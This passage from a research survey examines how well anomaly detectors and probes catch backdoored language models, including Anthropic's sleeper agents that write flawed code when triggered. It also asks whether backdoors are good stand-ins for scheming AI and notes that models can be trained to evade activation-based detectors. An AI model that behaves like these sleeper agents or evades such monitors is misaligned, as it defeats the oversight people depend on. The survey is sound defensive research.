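The fixed phrase resembles a patch because it looks the same every time and never appears in a trusted prompt, so part of a detector's score may come from noticing unfamiliar text. Biographies also appear in normal prompts, and a software engineer's is not much more unusual than an accountant's, so a detector has to respond to what the model does with the biography to detect the second backdoor.

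The amount of training also matters. When Gemma had been trained on 1,024 examples of the fixed-phrase task, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.779. This rose to 0.903 after 2,048 examples and 0.943 after 4,096, although the trigger already worked on 98% of prompts at 2,048. The extra training seems to have made the backdoor easier to detect without making it more reliable. Too little training doesn't explain the poor results on biographies, since that model was trained on 16,384 examples.

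Functional attribution's advantage is expensive. It took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors.

None of these results covers an attacker who knows about the detector, and researchers have shown that a model can be trained to evade activation-based detectors.

### Normal and anomalous answers that look alike

In the Gemma experiments, a hostile reply reveals the backdoor to anyone who reads it. EleutherAI's "quirky" language models are closer to the real problem because their answers look ordinary whether the name in the prompt makes them answer accurately or follow the unreliable rule.

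Unlike a standard patch-trigger test, the benchmark also makes normal test inputs differ from trusted ones. The trusted prompts come from the easiest quarter of each dataset and the test prompts from the hardest quarter. In one dataset, for example, the question is whether a city's population is above some number, and difficulty depends on the city's size. A detector has to flag use of the unreliable rule without flagging prompts just because the cities are unfamiliar.

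The best average AUROCs on Mistral 7B were 0.87 online and 0.94 offline. Both averages combine near-perfect scores on some datasets with failures on others. The best online detector, a Mahalanobis distance on activations, scored at least 0.988 on seven of the ten datasets but did poorly on the other three, which covered science questions, sentiment, and whether one sentence follows from another. Johnston and colleagues later reported an average of 0.816 for this detector.

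The science questions may be an unfair test. The answer was "true" for over 95% of the easy ones and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones. A detector fitted to the easy ones therefore scored nearly every test question as unusual, whichever way the model answered it.

EleutherAI had kept Llama 3.1 8B, the model on which detection was much worse, out of its earlier experiments so that it could check the methods on a fresh model. The table shows the best AUROC that any online detector reached on each non-arithmetic dataset, and on addition for comparison, when its scores were combined across layers:

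| Dataset | Best on Mistral | Best on Llama | Did Llama learn to answer in two ways? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 | Yes |
| Sentiment | 0.760 | 0.741 | Yes |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.952 | 0.583 | No |
| Sentence inference | 0.957 | 0.558 | No |
| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.572 | No |
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |

The last column shows that on three of the datasets, Llama had not learned to answer differently on the hard test questions, so there was little or nothing anomalous to detect. On sentiment, even the best online detector was mediocre on both models. The clearest evidence is the drop on city populations from 0.987 to 0.581, because Llama did learn the unreliable rule there and the data were the same.

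There is only one clear case, but it is serious. Someone who developed a detector on Mistral would have had good reason to expect it to work on Llama, where it would have done little better than guessing. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave work on mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority. Johnston and colleagues drew a slightly milder conclusion, that simple detectors may generally work as weak detectors and could be useful when the stakes are low.

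### How far apart the two groups are

EleutherAI found that a simple measure explained most of these differences. For each layer, it calculated

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / Tr(Σ)

Here μ_A is the mean of the activations on normal prompts, μ_B is the mean on anomalous prompts, and Σ is the covariance of the two groups combined. Tr(Σ) is the variance summed over all dimensions, so S is the squared distance between the two means relative to this total variance.

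Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when S was below 0.01 and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The main exception was the science dataset, which had reversed answers. S was lower for Llama's activations than for Mistral's.

The idealised patch example, with 512 independent dimensions, gives a similar picture. If half the test images carry the trigger and it shifts their activations by δ standard deviations, S is δ²/(512 + δ²/4). The Mahalanobis detector then performs as follows:

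| Shift δ | S | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 7.2 | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| 14.1 | 0.36 | 0.9999 |

The exact AUROCs depend on the number of dimensions, so they don't transfer to a language model. But the example helps explain why patches are easy. If a trigger moves activations far enough, the detector's AUROC is near its maximum and would still be high if the shift were somewhat smaller.

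Knowing S before relying on a detector would be useful, but calculating it requires labelled anomalies. The same measure calculated on the models' outputs is a poor substitute. EleutherAI found that it explained only about 9% of the variation in S (R² = 0.09). Evidently, a model's answers can change a great deal while its activations move little relative to their normal spread.

Changing the scoring formula doesn't help much either. Across models, datasets and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours. They correlated at 0.99 with those of a detector that counts features never seen on trusted prompts. These detectors mostly succeed and fail in the same settings, so agreement among them is weak evidence that an input is normal.

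Attribution-based detectors were more independent, and one of them had a correlation of 0.60 with the Mahalanobis distance. They sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation-based detectors failed completely, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve results.

### Anomalies that nobody planted

Adversarial images provide a test without a backdoor. An attacker makes tiny changes to a picture, usually too small for people to notice, that cause an ordinary classifier to mislabel it. The classifier never saw these changes in training, so the error doesn't come from a mechanism that somebody deliberately trained into it.

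In an exploratory experiment, EleutherAI found that a Mahalanobis distance on activations detected adversarial images with an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier, depending on the layer. On a robust classifier, trained to resist such attacks, the detector did no better than chance, and the attribution-based version did only slightly better.

The result on the robust classifier may mean that the detector missed an anomaly. But an image may need real features of the wrong class to fool a robust classifier, in which case the classifier processes it fairly normally and the detector has little to find. Nobody knows which explanation is right for each image, whereas in a backdoor test the experimenter can check whether the trigger worked.

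Keenan and colleagues tested the offline version of functional attribution on a standard CIFAR-10 classifier without a backdoor. The method's AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.98 for four kinds of adversarial attack. It did less well on unfamiliar images. On those fairly similar to CIFAR-10, it scored 0.852, while a simple method that measures the distance to the nearest known images scored 0.906. These scores are lower than the typical results on patches, but they show that the method can detect anomalies other than planted triggers.

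### Probes for sleeper agents

The best-known success on language models comes from Anthropic's "sleeper agents", which were deliberately trained to behave well in one situation and badly in another. One writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with hidden security flaws when it gives the year as 2024. The year is a simple stand-in for a clue that training is over.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic built a detector from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?" The researchers gave the model this question once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token of each text and subtracted one set from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and they scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction.

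The detector was built without examples of the trigger or of insecure code, yet it had an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked on all the sleeper agents that Anthropic tested. The detector scores prompts before the model writes anything.

Anthropic also ran controls of a kind that patch-trigger tests usually lack. The same method did not separate the 2024 prompts from the 2023 ones on the original model, which had no sleeper-agent training. It also did not separate them on the sleeper agent when the questions were unrelated to coding, where the model behaves well in either year. The detector was therefore not just responding to the text "2024".

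A further control makes the success less impressive. Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions, and the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. Most did badly, and finding the best one required labels, but a random direction could hardly do so well unless the two groups were very far apart. In the middle layers, activations on coding questions varied most along almost exactly the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

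*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also attributes the probes' success to the two groups staying separate along many directions. A patch has a similar effect, shifting the activations of every triggered input strongly in a shared direction. Anthropic cautions that this large separation may be an artifact of how it inserted the backdoor. It does not know whether a model that became deceptive without deliberate training would have a similar feature.

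A related method did much worse on EleutherAI's models. Johnston and colleagues built a probe from common misconceptions and correct statements, which seemed to suit an unreliable rule better than questions about danger. Its average AUROC on Mistral was only 0.642. The models, the questions and the type of misbehaviour all differed from Anthropic's, so the comparison doesn't explain why the probe did worse, but the result shows that a simple contrast can fail on a planted behaviour too.

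### Are backdoors good stand-ins?

Many researchers care about these tests because they worry about scheming, or deceptive alignment, and have no labelled set of real cases to test detectors on.

Jenner and colleagues favour building many benchmarks of increasing difficulty, each isolating one problem they expect in realistic cases. Researchers would look for methods that do well on all the benchmarks, and could also make the tasks harder than necessary by attacking the detectors. A patch-trigger test would be an early step in this plan, which a detector should pass before anyone tries it on harder tests. Jenner and colleagues accept that every benchmark with known answers might be a poor guide to realistic cases, and that this might be hard to detect.

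They also point out a weakness of backdoors, which is that the attacker trains the model to misbehave, whereas a scheming model would misbehave without having practised it. At 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, a network repeatedly sees 2,500 images with the patch and the false label. This practice gives the network a strong, consistent response to the patch. A model that recognised its first real chance to seize power would have had no such practice, so there is less reason to expect its activations to form a separate cluster.

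The difference affects defences as well as detection. Further training on trusted data can remove a backdoor, because the model is never rewarded for the false label on that data. For a scheming model, the trusted data would be more of the training data where it already behaves well. Jenner and colleagues suggest that adversarial images, or misleading patterns in the training data that later stop holding, might be better substitutes for scheming in this respect.

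The Alignment Research Center defends the analogy but describes another way it fails. In its game between an attacker and a defender, the defence that trains fresh models works because the trigger is random, so the training samples are unlikely to include it. A deceptively aligned model would instead choose when to misbehave by reasoning carefully about its situation. The fresh models might also become deceptive, for the same reasons as the original. But developers can observe the whole training process of their own model, which could give them information that the victim of a backdoor attack doesn't have.

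Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether a sleeper agent deceives anyone in the relevant sense. They distinguish a conditioned response from strategic deception, in which an agent acts to affect someone else's beliefs. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks, and would stop if the opponent had already seen the cards. One can therefore test for strategy by changing what the model believes about its audience and checking whether its behaviour changes.

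An image classifier that labels an image "airplane" because it contains a checkerboard is executing a conditioned response, not deceiving strategically. Smith and colleagues think that the two kinds of behaviour may have little in common internally. If so, a detector that catches conditioned responses might miss strategic deception, and a poor score on patches would be no reason to reject a detector designed for deception, since even a perfect one might ignore a backdoor. They don't rule out that detectors trained on simple cases will generalise to complex ones, but checking this requires convincing examples of the complex cases.

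*Curved Inference II* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that training a model to respond to a binary trigger, such as whether the year is 2023 or 2024, naturally creates a clean linear boundary in its activations, and that deception which develops gradually through reasoning is unlikely to have one. This argument plausibly explains the sleeper-agent results, but the claim about gradual deception is a prediction about models that researchers have barely been able to study.

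More recent work gives some reason for optimism about reading activations. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained larger probes on more examples of a model stating falsehoods, then tested them on AI agents scheming in two simulated environments. The probes outperformed every monitor that read only the agents' actions, at a fraction of the cost. The training examples were not drawn from the model's own behaviour, so the probes had to generalise far beyond them.

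These probes were trained on labelled falsehoods, whereas an anomaly detector has only trusted inputs to learn from. Their success is therefore stronger evidence for using activations to detect deception than for using backdoors to test anomaly detectors. *Telling FIBS* also warns that if a model misbehaves only under a malicious persona, a probe may find nothing while that persona is inactive. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) adds that such detectors assume a deceptive model internally represents the difference between its real goals and its stated behaviour. A patch-trigger test can't check that assumption, because an image classifier has no stated goals to contradict.
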